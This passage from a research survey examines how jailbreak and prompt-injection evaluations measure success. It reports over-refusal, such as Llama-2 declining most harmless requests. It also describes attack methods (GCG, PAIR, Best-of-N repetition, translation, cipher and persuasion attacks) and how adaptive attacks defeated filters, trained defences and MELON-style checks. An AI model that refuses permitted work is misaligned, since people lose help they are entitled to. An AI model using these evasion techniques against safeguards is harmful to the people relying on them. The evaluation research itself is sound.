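A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, so researchers built tests of over-refusal, which measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. XSTest, from 2023, and the later OR-Bench contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For example, a cautious model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest appeared in the same year as AdvBench, so it can't have been a reaction to years of competition on ASR. But it measures what ASR leaves out, and later benchmarks used it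 or copied the idea.

Chao and colleagues paired each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. One harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its partner asks for a description of businesses that have misused donations. These are their results for two undefended models:

| | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request | 69% | 0% |
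| ASR of GCG | 80% | 3% |
| ASR of a popular handwritten prompt | 90% | 0% |
| ASR of a prompt template improved by random search | 89% | 90% |
| Harmless requests refused | 9% | over 60% |

The first three attacks almost never succeeded against Llama-2. The last two rows show that it also refused most of the harmless requests, and that this caution didn't protect it from a different attack. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless requests are borderline, so companies might disagree about whether to answer them.

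This second measurement had little influence on the ranking. JailbreakBench flags a new defence or model only if it refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests, so one that refused 85% would appear without a flag. Luo and Han give usefulness more weight. They discard the defences that most damage a model's answers to ordinary questions before testing the rest against attacks.

Comparing attacked and unmodified prompts can also hide over-refusal. The MLCommons researchers found that the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, but three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked. These models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for, or they may not have understood the disguised requests. The MLCommons team recommends reading safety scores alongside capability scores, because "a system that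 does nothing is vacuously safe".

Robust accuracy partly avoids this problem because it can't exceed clean accuracy, which is low for a useless classifier. ASR has no built-in penalty for a useless model, so jailbreak researchers need a separate test to detect one. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreak studies treat safety as refusing harmful prompts, a practice that other researchers increasingly question.

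### An attacker without limits and a success without a definition

The two headline metrics look alike, since both are percentages that an attack pushes in one direction. They rest on different assumptions:

| | Robust accuracy | ASR for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may do | Change each pixel by up to ε | Usually write any prompt |
| What counts as success | A label that differs from the true one | A response that a judge considers harmful |
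| How a useless model scores | Badly | Perfectly, if it refuses everything |
| What a failed attack may mean | The search was too weak | The search was too weak, or the judge was wrong |

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why the limit is missing in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. The right answer for an image depends on the image, but some chatbot answers are unacceptable whatever the prompt. Zou and colleagues had counted this as an advantage. It does make the attacker more realistic, and it removes the problem of altered images that no longer fit their labels.

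But jailbreak researchers have no agreed substitute for the norm ball as a basis for comparing defences. One attacker may send a single prompt, another may send thousands, and some may retrain the model. An attacker can also get a model to produce a harmful text by asking it to repeat that text, but learns nothing new by doing so. This would count as a success on AdvBench's list of exact strings, the only part of the benchmark that defined success as precisely as misclassification.

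Attacks are also harder to search for on language models. On images, following the gradient finds stronger attacks than people can find by hand. Rando and colleagues report that people still do better than automated methods on language models, often by using several turns or persuasion. A low ASR under automated attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety than high robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

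Rando and colleagues see little hope of giving language models defences backed by proofs, like the certificates for image models, because "harmful" has no formal definition and nobody has agreed on which prompts to rule out.

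## When can two attack success rates be compared?

A paper that introduces a jailbreak usually lists its attack success rate next to those of older attacks and concludes that the attack with the highest rate is the best. Chouldechova and colleagues use the analogy of a medical trial to argue that these comparisons often don't support that conclusion. A trial can compare two drugs by the share of patients who survive for three years on each. But if 65% of patients on the new drug survived for two years and 40% on the old drug survived for three, those figures wouldn't show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part. Some well-known jailbreak papers make the equivalent mistake.

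### What a rate estimates

A survival rate is useful because it estimates something about patients outside the trial. In the same way, an ASR measured on 100 requests estimates the probability that an attack will achieve a goal of some kind. That probability depends on four choices:

- which goals the attacker has, and how common each one is
- the conditions of the attack, such as the model, its settings and the attacker's resources
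- which responses would count as harmful if an ideal expert read them
- how several attempts at one goal combine into a single success or failure

Two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and each study measures its own probability accurately. Using the same test on two models doesn't guarantee this, because the judge may make more mistakes with one model than with the other. The tests also don't always have to be identical. For example, researchers comparing toxic speech in English and French need the same definition of toxic speech but different test material for each language.

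Poorly chosen test requests can make an attack success rate (ASR) misleading. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, using 160 requests that were meant to break AI companies' rules. Between 31% and 52% of these requests succeeded without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, might break it for seven, and clearly would not for two. The ASR of over 80% that Chu and colleagues reported for this category on two OpenAI models is therefore weak evidence of political misuse.

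Comparisons between categories have a similar problem. If the requests about crime are blatant and those about adult content are mild, a model will seem more vulnerable on adult content because it is more likely to comply with mild requests.

### One try against 392

Huang and colleagues proposed a jailbreak called generation exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. They reported an ASR of 89% on Llama-2-13B, compared with 31% for GCG.

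"Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation" counted attempts differently for the two methods it compared. For its own method, it generated eight responses with each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the request counted as a success if the judge considered that response harmful. For GCG, it ran 500 steps of the search and then generated one response. Its own method's 89% success rate is therefore based on a response selected from 392, while GCG's 31% is based on a single response.

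If each response succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $K$ responses succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

For a request that a model answers only once in a hundred tries, this gives:

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

Anyone can therefore raise a jailbreak's ASR by repeating it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which GCG would also get 392 chances, drawn from the 500 texts it tries during its search. Without GCG's ASR under those conditions, 89% and 31% don't show which attack is stronger. Even with the same number of responses, the attacks would take different amounts of effort, because GCG also needs a lot of computation to find its texts.

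Huang and colleagues also concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues generated 49 responses per request with each setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is), but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

Two models with the same one-shot rate can have very different best-of-49 rates, depending on how their failures are spread across requests. Suppose one model always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and never the other 80. Its one-shot and best-of-49 rates are both 20%. A second model answers each of the 100 requests one time in five. Its one-shot rate is also 20%, but its best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. Raising the temperature makes a model behave more like the second one.

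Sending an unaltered request many times can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu's 160 requests this way to Llama-2-7B, at a temperature of 2.0, and took the best of 50 responses to each. The ASR was 83%. Chu and colleagues had also allowed about 50 tries per request. Their best jailbreak reached 88% on this model, and most of the others reached less than 60%. The two groups used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. A temperature of 2.0 also produces erratic text, which a judge may wrongly label harmful.

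*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a similar test at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, in which Llama-2-7B received 50 AdvBench requests without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none of the three judges counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% by a judge that checks for refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by a stricter judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put it at about 42%. Repetition alone therefore probably broke the model's safety training on nearly half of the requests, but much of the 100% came from the first judge counting failed attempts as successes.

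Changing the number of tries allowed can also reverse a ranking. The same researchers compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, scored 32% with one response per request, while a method that keeps rewriting the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses. When both could use at most five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting method scored 16%. The second comparison also used one rewriting search instead of five separate ones, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

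As with randomised image defences, the right way to count successes depends on whether the attacker can keep trying, as most chatbot users can. Either way, a comparison needs the same number of attempts, K, on both sides, and ideally results for several values of K.

### The average, the best and any variant

Many jailbreaks come in dozens of variants, so attempts can also be combined across variants. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use "Top-1" for two different rates. In one paper it is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds, and in another it is the success rate of the single best variant.

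*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* gives an idea of how much this matters. One of its tests covers 36 variants of bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a made-up code and then sends the request in that code. On 100 HarmBench requests, the results were:

| Model | Average variant | Best variant | At least one variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 81% | 100% |
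| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 17% | 43% |

Two papers could report 16% and 100% for the same attack on the same model, if one averages over the attack's 36 variants and the other counts a success whenever any variant works. The paper that tested these variants concludes that the best one's 81% overstates the attack's typical performance by a factor of five. But the average depends on how many weak variants the researchers include, and a sensible attacker wouldn't use those. The 100% figure is more relevant to a defender, because an attacker can try all 36 variants.

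If researchers choose the best of 36 attack variants using the same requests on which they report its success rate, part of its lead is luck. Testing the chosen variant on new requests removes the effect of that luck.

### How judge errors change a rate

Even when two studies aim at the same quantity, the judge can distort the result. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $h$ the judge's hit rate (the share of real successes it recognises) and $f$ its false-alarm rate (the share of failures it mistakes for successes). With one response per request, the expected measured rate is

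$$\text{measured ASR} = h\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's hit rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false-alarm rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

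For system A, the measured rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. System B looks 14 points more vulnerable only because the judge labels B's responses "harmful" more readily. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

In practice, a judge's errors can vary between models. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their judges often misclassified a type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In another of their tests, the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. Their jailbreak had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a language model as judge.

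If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured ASR} - f}{h - f}$$

This gives 50% for both systems in the example. In practice, researchers have to estimate $h$ and $f$ separately for each model and each attack, using responses that people have labelled.

Two attack success rates can be ranked despite an imperfect judge if the gap between them is large enough. Suppose researchers know only that the judge's hit rate is between 76% and 90% and its false-alarm rate is between 16% and 30%. A measured success rate of 30% then corresponds to a true rate between 0% and 23%, and a measured 70% to one between 67% and 90%. These ranges don't overlap, so the ranking holds. The 46% and 60% in the table are too close together to rank this way.

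Few papers make the correction, and it is easy to get wrong. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which introduces a multi-turn jailbreak, reports a measured ASR of 70.6% and a corrected rate of about 70%, using a false-alarm rate of 12% and a miss rate of 15%. With those figures the formula gives (0.706 − 0.12)/(0.85 − 0.12) ≈ 0.80, so the paper's corrected rate is about ten points too low.

### The same responses under different judges

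In June 2026, Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges on 596 responses that people had already labelled for HarmBench. One judge was HarmBench's trained classifier. The others were small general-purpose language models that Gao asked whether each response complied with the request. The ASR in the last column follows from Gao's other figures:

| Judge | Real successes it found | Its "harmful" verdicts that were right | Resulting ASR |
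|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

The same responses could therefore support a paper reporting a serious weakness or one reporting a nearly safe model. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the three language models, and larger models might do much better. The classifier also had an advantage because its developers had collected these responses to validate it.

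Gao took responses that each judge had correctly identified as harmful and added one sentence of refusal to the start. The three language-model judges then reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, while the classifier reversed only 0.4%. A model that habitually apologises before complying would therefore look much safer when judged by a language model than by the classifier.

Gao recommends multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. This works well for the classifier here, since 53% × 0.835 is 44%, close to the human figure. It can't correct Qwen2.5-7B's ASR, because that judge misses most of the real successes. Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed. On Gao's sample, the classifier's false-alarm rate was about 16%. If a weak attack truly succeeded 2% of the time, the classifier would report about 18%, and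 multiplying by 0.835 would still leave 15%, while the formula with $h$ and $f$ would correctly return 2%.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) kept the judge's instructions fixed and changed only the language model used as the judge. The ASR of I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, was 6% with one judge, 10% with a second and 88% with a third. I-GCG narrowly beat PAIR with the third judge, by 88% to 84%, but PAIR won with the second, by 68% to 10%. The judge also guided the attacks while they searched, so these differences reflect both how well the attacks worked and how strictly the judge scored them.

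Davis and colleagues instead propose showing the judge, a language model, only the response and asking it to infer the original request. A second step compares the inferred request with the original and with similar decoys. If it matches the original better than the decoy in most comparisons, the jailbreak counts as a success. This method narrowed the range of success rates for I-GCG to between 36% and 48%. It almost never counts a refusal as a success, but it misses many real successes when the response is too incomplete to reveal the request.

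### More tries, more false alarms

Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to count a failed attack as a success. Suppose a model gives 392 harmless responses to a request, and the judge wrongly flags each one with a probability of 1%. By the same formula as before, there is a 98% chance that the judge flags at least one response and the attack is counted as a success.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect using 6,642 human labels on responses from four models. They examined Best-of-N especially closely. This attack makes small random changes to a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times in their tests. In one comparison, on the small model Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of the attacks they tested, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision for that attack.

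Schwinn and colleagues also report that four widely used judges performed only slightly better than chance, but on an unusually difficult sample. To save money, they had people label only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify, and left many responses that the other judge had wrongly flagged. Gao found the HarmBench classifier to be 90% accurate on a more ordinary mixture. But a long attack that stops at the first flagged response selects for these difficult cases, so the lower figure may be more relevant to Best-of-N.

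Using several judges at once didn't solve the problem, because on some requests all of them were wrong. Collecting several flagged responses per request before declaring success helped more.

### Empty jailbreaks

An attack can get past a model's refusals without getting a useful answer. One paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and printed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the full responses were mostly vague or incoherent and contained no usable information about explosives.

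Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, scores how useful a response would be to the attacker:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A language model decides whether the response is a refusal and rates its specificity and convincingness, each from 1 to 5. The program rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0, and any other response scores the average of the two rescaled ratings. For example, an answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5.

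Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks and compared automated scores with those ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were off by less than 0.03.

The StrongREJECT paper also compared each method's ranking of the jailbreaks with people's ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. StrongREJECT's two versions scored 0.85 and 0.90, and the HarmBench classifier scored 0.82. The refusal-phrase search scored −0.39, so it tended to rank less useful jailbreaks higher.

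With the new scoring, most of 37 jailbreaks did substantially worse than reported in the papers that introduced them. PAIR and a method that rewrites requests using persuasion techniques stood out as effective. Two versions of GCG worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B. The models were still far from safe, because an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would nearly always have got a full score.

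### Which attacks rose and which fell

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, gives the clearest view of how a change of judge reorders attacks. The researchers tested eight attacks on three models with 50 AdvBench requests each, and scored them with a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier and a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The table averages their results over the three models:

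| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions | Rank, phrases to StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% | 1st to 8th |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% | 2nd to 6th |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% | 3rd to 5th |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% | joint 4th to 4th |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% | joint 4th to 2nd |
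| AutoDAN, which evolves prompts | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% | 6th to 3rd |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% | 7th to 1st |
| Examples of harmful answers | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% | 8th to 7th |

The translation attack's success rate fell the most. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 translated the request back into English instead of answering it. These responses contain no refusal phrase, but they are of no use to anyone.

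The judges rank the attacks differently, so they differ in more than strictness. The classifier gave translation a success rate of 62.7% and DeepInception zero, while the StrongREJECT instructions gave translation almost zero and put DeepInception second. The classifier may miss harmful content inside a story, or the language model may score fiction too highly. Without human labels for these responses, nobody can tell which.

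Persuasion's first place is also somewhat suspect, because the same language model wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the results. Souly and colleagues had rated persuasion highly with a different judge, which makes the result more believable. PAIR's ranking is harder to interpret, because it was among the best attacks in their tests but came sixth in the later study under the same scoring instructions. The later study used a weaker model to write PAIR's prompts and allowed only three searches of three rounds each, which may explain the drop.

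### Lost answer quality

A judge that doesn't know the subject won't notice when a specific and convincing answer is wrong. Checking bomb-making instructions would take an expert, and most models have no version without safety training to compare with.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both difficulties by making models refuse harmless questions. They told or trained Llama models to refuse questions on mathematics or biology, then used jailbreaks to get answers, which they could check against the correct ones. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

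$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. It is separate from the success rate because jailbroken accuracy is measured only on the questions the model answers. Llama-3.1-70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. PAIR's tax on these problems was as high as 91%, so the jailbroken model got fewer than one in ten of its answers right, even though PAIR had been instructed to change only the text around each question.

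Other attacks reduced accuracy little or not at all. These included retraining the model to answer again and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of the model complying. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy. Suppose one attack gets an answer 99% of the time but removes 91% of the model's accuracy, while another gets an answer only 20% of the time but leaves accuracy unchanged. If the model's original accuracy is 93.9%, the first attack yields correct answers to about 8% of questions and the second to about 19%, even though the first has the higher ASR.

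Training a model to refuse arithmetic is artificial, so another experiment tested the existing safety training of Claude 3.5 Haiku by rewriting maths problems to mention bombs or drugs. The jailbreaks PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time. Accuracy still fell, but by at most 26%, much less than in the artificial setting.

The loss of capability that jailbreaks cause may be disappearing. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of mostly biological questions. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes these models. On average, the jailbreaks reduced performance by 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and by 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with its maximum amount of reasoning. The strongest jailbreak tested reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%.

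Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement when they compared Llama models of three sizes. The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 hid the request in a cipher, and weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They advise developers not to rely on the possibility that jailbreaks will make a model's answers worse.

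A falling jailbreak tax makes attack success rate (ASR) more informative, since a jailbroken answer from a strong model is more likely to be good. But it also means that taxes measured on older models can't be used to discount a high ASR today.

### What one success proves

Chouldechova and colleagues do not criticize the use of jailbreaking to find examples of failure. A response shows that a model can fail if a person has read it and confirmed that it gives real help with a harmful request. It doesn't matter whether the attacker needed one try or 392, which judge flagged the response, or how other attacks performed. Developers can study the example and try to fix the weakness. An attack success rate above zero also shows that the model can fail, as long as somebody has confirmed at least one of the successes it counts.

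Failed attacks prove much less, as with image classifiers. If 392 independent tries at one request all fail, we can conclude only that each try probably has less than about a 0.8% chance of success. Even if that chance were 0.5%, an attacker who made 1,000 tries would succeed at least once more than 99% of the time.

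## Why did defences with near-zero attack success rates turn out to be breakable?

A reported attack success rate (ASR) near zero can mean either that the defence is strong or that the attacks were weak. For image defences, the attacks had usually been weak. Many papers on language models still tested defences on a static attack set, a fixed collection of inputs reused against every defence. Most of those inputs had worked on some earlier model.

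### Recognising old attacks

A filter that blocks only exact copies of the 500 jailbreaks on a public list would have an attack success rate of 0% on that list, but anyone could get past it by changing a comma. Real defences generalise better than this, but testing them on the same list doesn't measure how much better.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in defences against prompt injection. These defences protect agents, which are language models that use tools, for example to read email or make payments. Most check whether the material an agent reads resembles a known injection, but the attacker writes that material and can reword it without changing its goal. The paper favours checking whether the agent's next action serves the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite.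 It reports a similar problem in defences that train the model on attacks. Developers tend to build the training examples from a few templates, so the model learns to resist little beyond those templates.

A static list of attacks also goes out of date. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024, gives agents office tasks in a simulated environment and hides injections in what they read. By 2025 its standard injection no longer worked at all on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence added to that model, even one that did nothing, would have scored a perfect 0%. An attack that adapted to the model still succeeded 75% of the time.

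### Using the judge as a filter

A defence can also score perfectly by copying the test. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50 of 100 requests, and the judge recognises 40 of them. The developer then uses the same judge as a filter, which replaces every answer it flags with a refusal:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that reach the user | 50 | 10 |
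| Harmful answers that the judge counts | 40 | 0 |
| Measured ASR | 40% | 0% |

Using the benchmark's judge to filter a model's answers does some good, but the measured attack success rate would be 0% however many harmful answers the judge missed. An attacker who looked for harmful answers that the judge misses could raise the true rate without changing the measured one. Rando and colleagues point out that the filter only has to be similar to the judge for this to happen. JailbreakBench's ban on using its own judge in a defence therefore removes only the most obvious case.

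### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported what happened when they attacked twelve well-known defences with attacks that could adapt. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences were of four kinds:

- **Prompting.** Three defences add text to the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material.
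- **Training.** Three train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Four use a separate classifier to flag suspicious inputs or outputs.
- **Secret knowledge.** Two run a hidden check. One of them asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to do so as a sign of an injection.

The team used four kinds of attack, all of which used the result of one attempt to guide the next. The first followed gradients, as GCG does. The second trained a language model by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, to write better attacks. The third had a language model revise the most promising earlier attempts, and the fourth relied on human attackers. For each defence, the team chose the methods that seemed most likely to work.

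The originally reported ASR was near zero for most of the twelve defences, but the new attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo, which the adaptive search raised to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench request the team tried.

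Automated attackers can exploit a judge's mistakes too. One program used by Nasr and colleagues learned to score highly in a way that revealed nothing about the defence, so they checked all the successful attacks by hand.

They also varied the model behind the defence, which made a large difference. The table compares AgentDojo's standard injection with the adaptive search, which had up to 800 tries in each of 80 scenarios:

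| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
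| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (secret knowledge) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard and MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro completely in the static test. PIGuard still helped somewhat under the adaptive attack, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

On GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack's success rate never exceeded 81%, so the "above 90%" figure partly reflects how vulnerable the other models were. Some defences also seem to have helped on GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust, cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Protect AI's rate was 81%, but its figures leave out some scenarios, so the difference from the undefended 75% isn't evidence that the filter made the model more vulnerable.

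The defence MELON was expected to benefit from secrecy, and it did, but most attacks succeeded without inside knowledge. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. On a Llama model, an attacker who knew nothing about this check succeeded in 76% of scenarios, and one who had read how it works succeeded in 95%.

### A competition with 500 people

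For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges paired a model with an AgentDojo task, and some included a defence. The participants beat all 40 without being told that a defence might be running.

People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares many people with a single run of the search, which might well have done better with several runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

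The competition also produced some very low success rates. With MELON protecting a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons before it acts, only 0.4% of submissions worked, compared with 11.1% without MELON. At least one attacker still broke the defence. The competition rewarded short attacks, so people kept submitting after they had won, and the success rate per submission therefore depends partly on how they competed.

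### When adaptive attacks are weak too

He and colleagues independently repeated the comparison with seven of these defences on two small models. They took the worst attack success rate for each defence and averaged these rates. On Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 points.

These gaps are much smaller than those Nasr's team found, although the two groups used different models and attacks. Even these smaller gaps may be overstated, because He et al. ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. They explain that running every adaptive attack on all the cases would have cost too much.

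They then proposed a defence that trains the model to reason about whether an action fits the user's task. None of six adaptive attacks exceeded a 10% success rate against it. This is a better test than most of the twelve defences had passed. However, the developers chose the attacks, and image defences often failed only when outsiders tested them.

A low attack success rate under adaptive attack still depends on the attacker's skill. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) used language models of different strengths as attackers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon withstood every attack from three weaker Gemini models, but not every attack from Gemini 4 Argon itself.

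### Why the lesson from images did not carry over

By 2020, nearly all developers of image defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged that the testing of language model defences was worse than the testing of image defences had been a decade earlier.

Researchers are unlikely to have forgotten how the earlier image defences failed, because some of the same people were involved in the later work. David Wagner, who had co-written the 2017 and 2018 papers that broke many image defences, was in the group that developed StruQ, one of the twelve defences. Chawin Sitawarin, another member of the group, later helped break StruQ. Florian Tramèr, who had led the 2020 study of thirteen image defences, helped create AgentDojo.

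A better explanation is that automated attacks on text are weak and need a lot of computation. PGD can attack an image in ten or twenty steps. GCG takes 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each, for a total of 256,000 queries to produce a text of about 20 tokens. Skilled people still routinely outperform these automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that this is normal in computer security, where the best attacks usually come from human ingenuity, and that image research was the exception. Researchers moved on to language models expecting an automated attack as effective as PGD. Automated attacks were even more limited for prompt injection. As late as June 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) called research on them underdeveloped.

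Weak attacks also made a useful check from image research unusable for language models. In image research, an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, so a failure suggests that the test is faulty. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note that attacks on language models already have no such limit and often fail anyway, so researchers can no longer use a failure to detect a faulty test.

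But the difficulty of attacking text is only part of the explanation. Nasr and colleagues used existing attack ideas, and their successful searches typically took between 13 and 110 tries, depending on the defence and the model. Developers could have found many of these failures themselves, at least once a capable language model was available to write the attacks.

Human testing is expensive if it means running a competition. The prizes alone came to about $500 per challenge, before the cost of building the website and settling disputes. A company can easily afford that, but a doctoral student may not be able to. However, developers can spend an afternoon trying to break their own defence for almost nothing, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, so cost doesn't explain why so few papers report having tried.

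Static lists are also much easier to share. Anyone can download one, run it on a new defence the same day, and put the result in a table next to everyone else's. Kurakin and colleagues found that researchers seldom publish their adaptive attackers because they fear misuse, so others can't rerun them when a new model comes out. The only public one they could find broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on a defended Gemini model, while their own attacker broke 6 with at most 25 tries each. A developer who wants to compare a defence with earlier ones may have no practical alternative to a static list or a weak public attack.

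Finally, reviewers may have pushed authors towards static lists by asking for the standard table, but this is a guess, since nobody seems to have studied the reviews. Reviewers at leading conferences did accept several of the twelve defences, so they can't have insisted on attacks strong enough to break them. Some of these papers included adaptive tests, but the tests were too weak.

Proposals for reform could add to that pressure. In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues blamed the field's slow progress on a narrow focus on benchmark numbers. To make results comparable, they wanted reviewers to "actively discourage" attacks that lack public code or aren't part of an established framework. They also called adaptive attacks crucial, but these are tailored to a particular defence and so are hard to fit into a shared framework. A reviewer who applied the rule strictly might reject the tests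 that exposed the twelve defences.

The same paper predicted that few outsiders would re-evaluate language model defences, because doing so takes too much time and money. Nasr's team did it eight months later, with members from three of the richest AI companies. Time, money and convenience together best explain the repeated mistake. Even researchers who knew the history well would have been tempted to use a quick attack, and a near-zero attack success rate in a table doesn't show how long the attack took.

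### Problems that became harder

Rando and colleagues think better testing wouldn't be enough, because the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their 2025 paper reappeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, under the blunter title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. It covers six research areas, several of which have changed in ways that go beyond jailbreaks.

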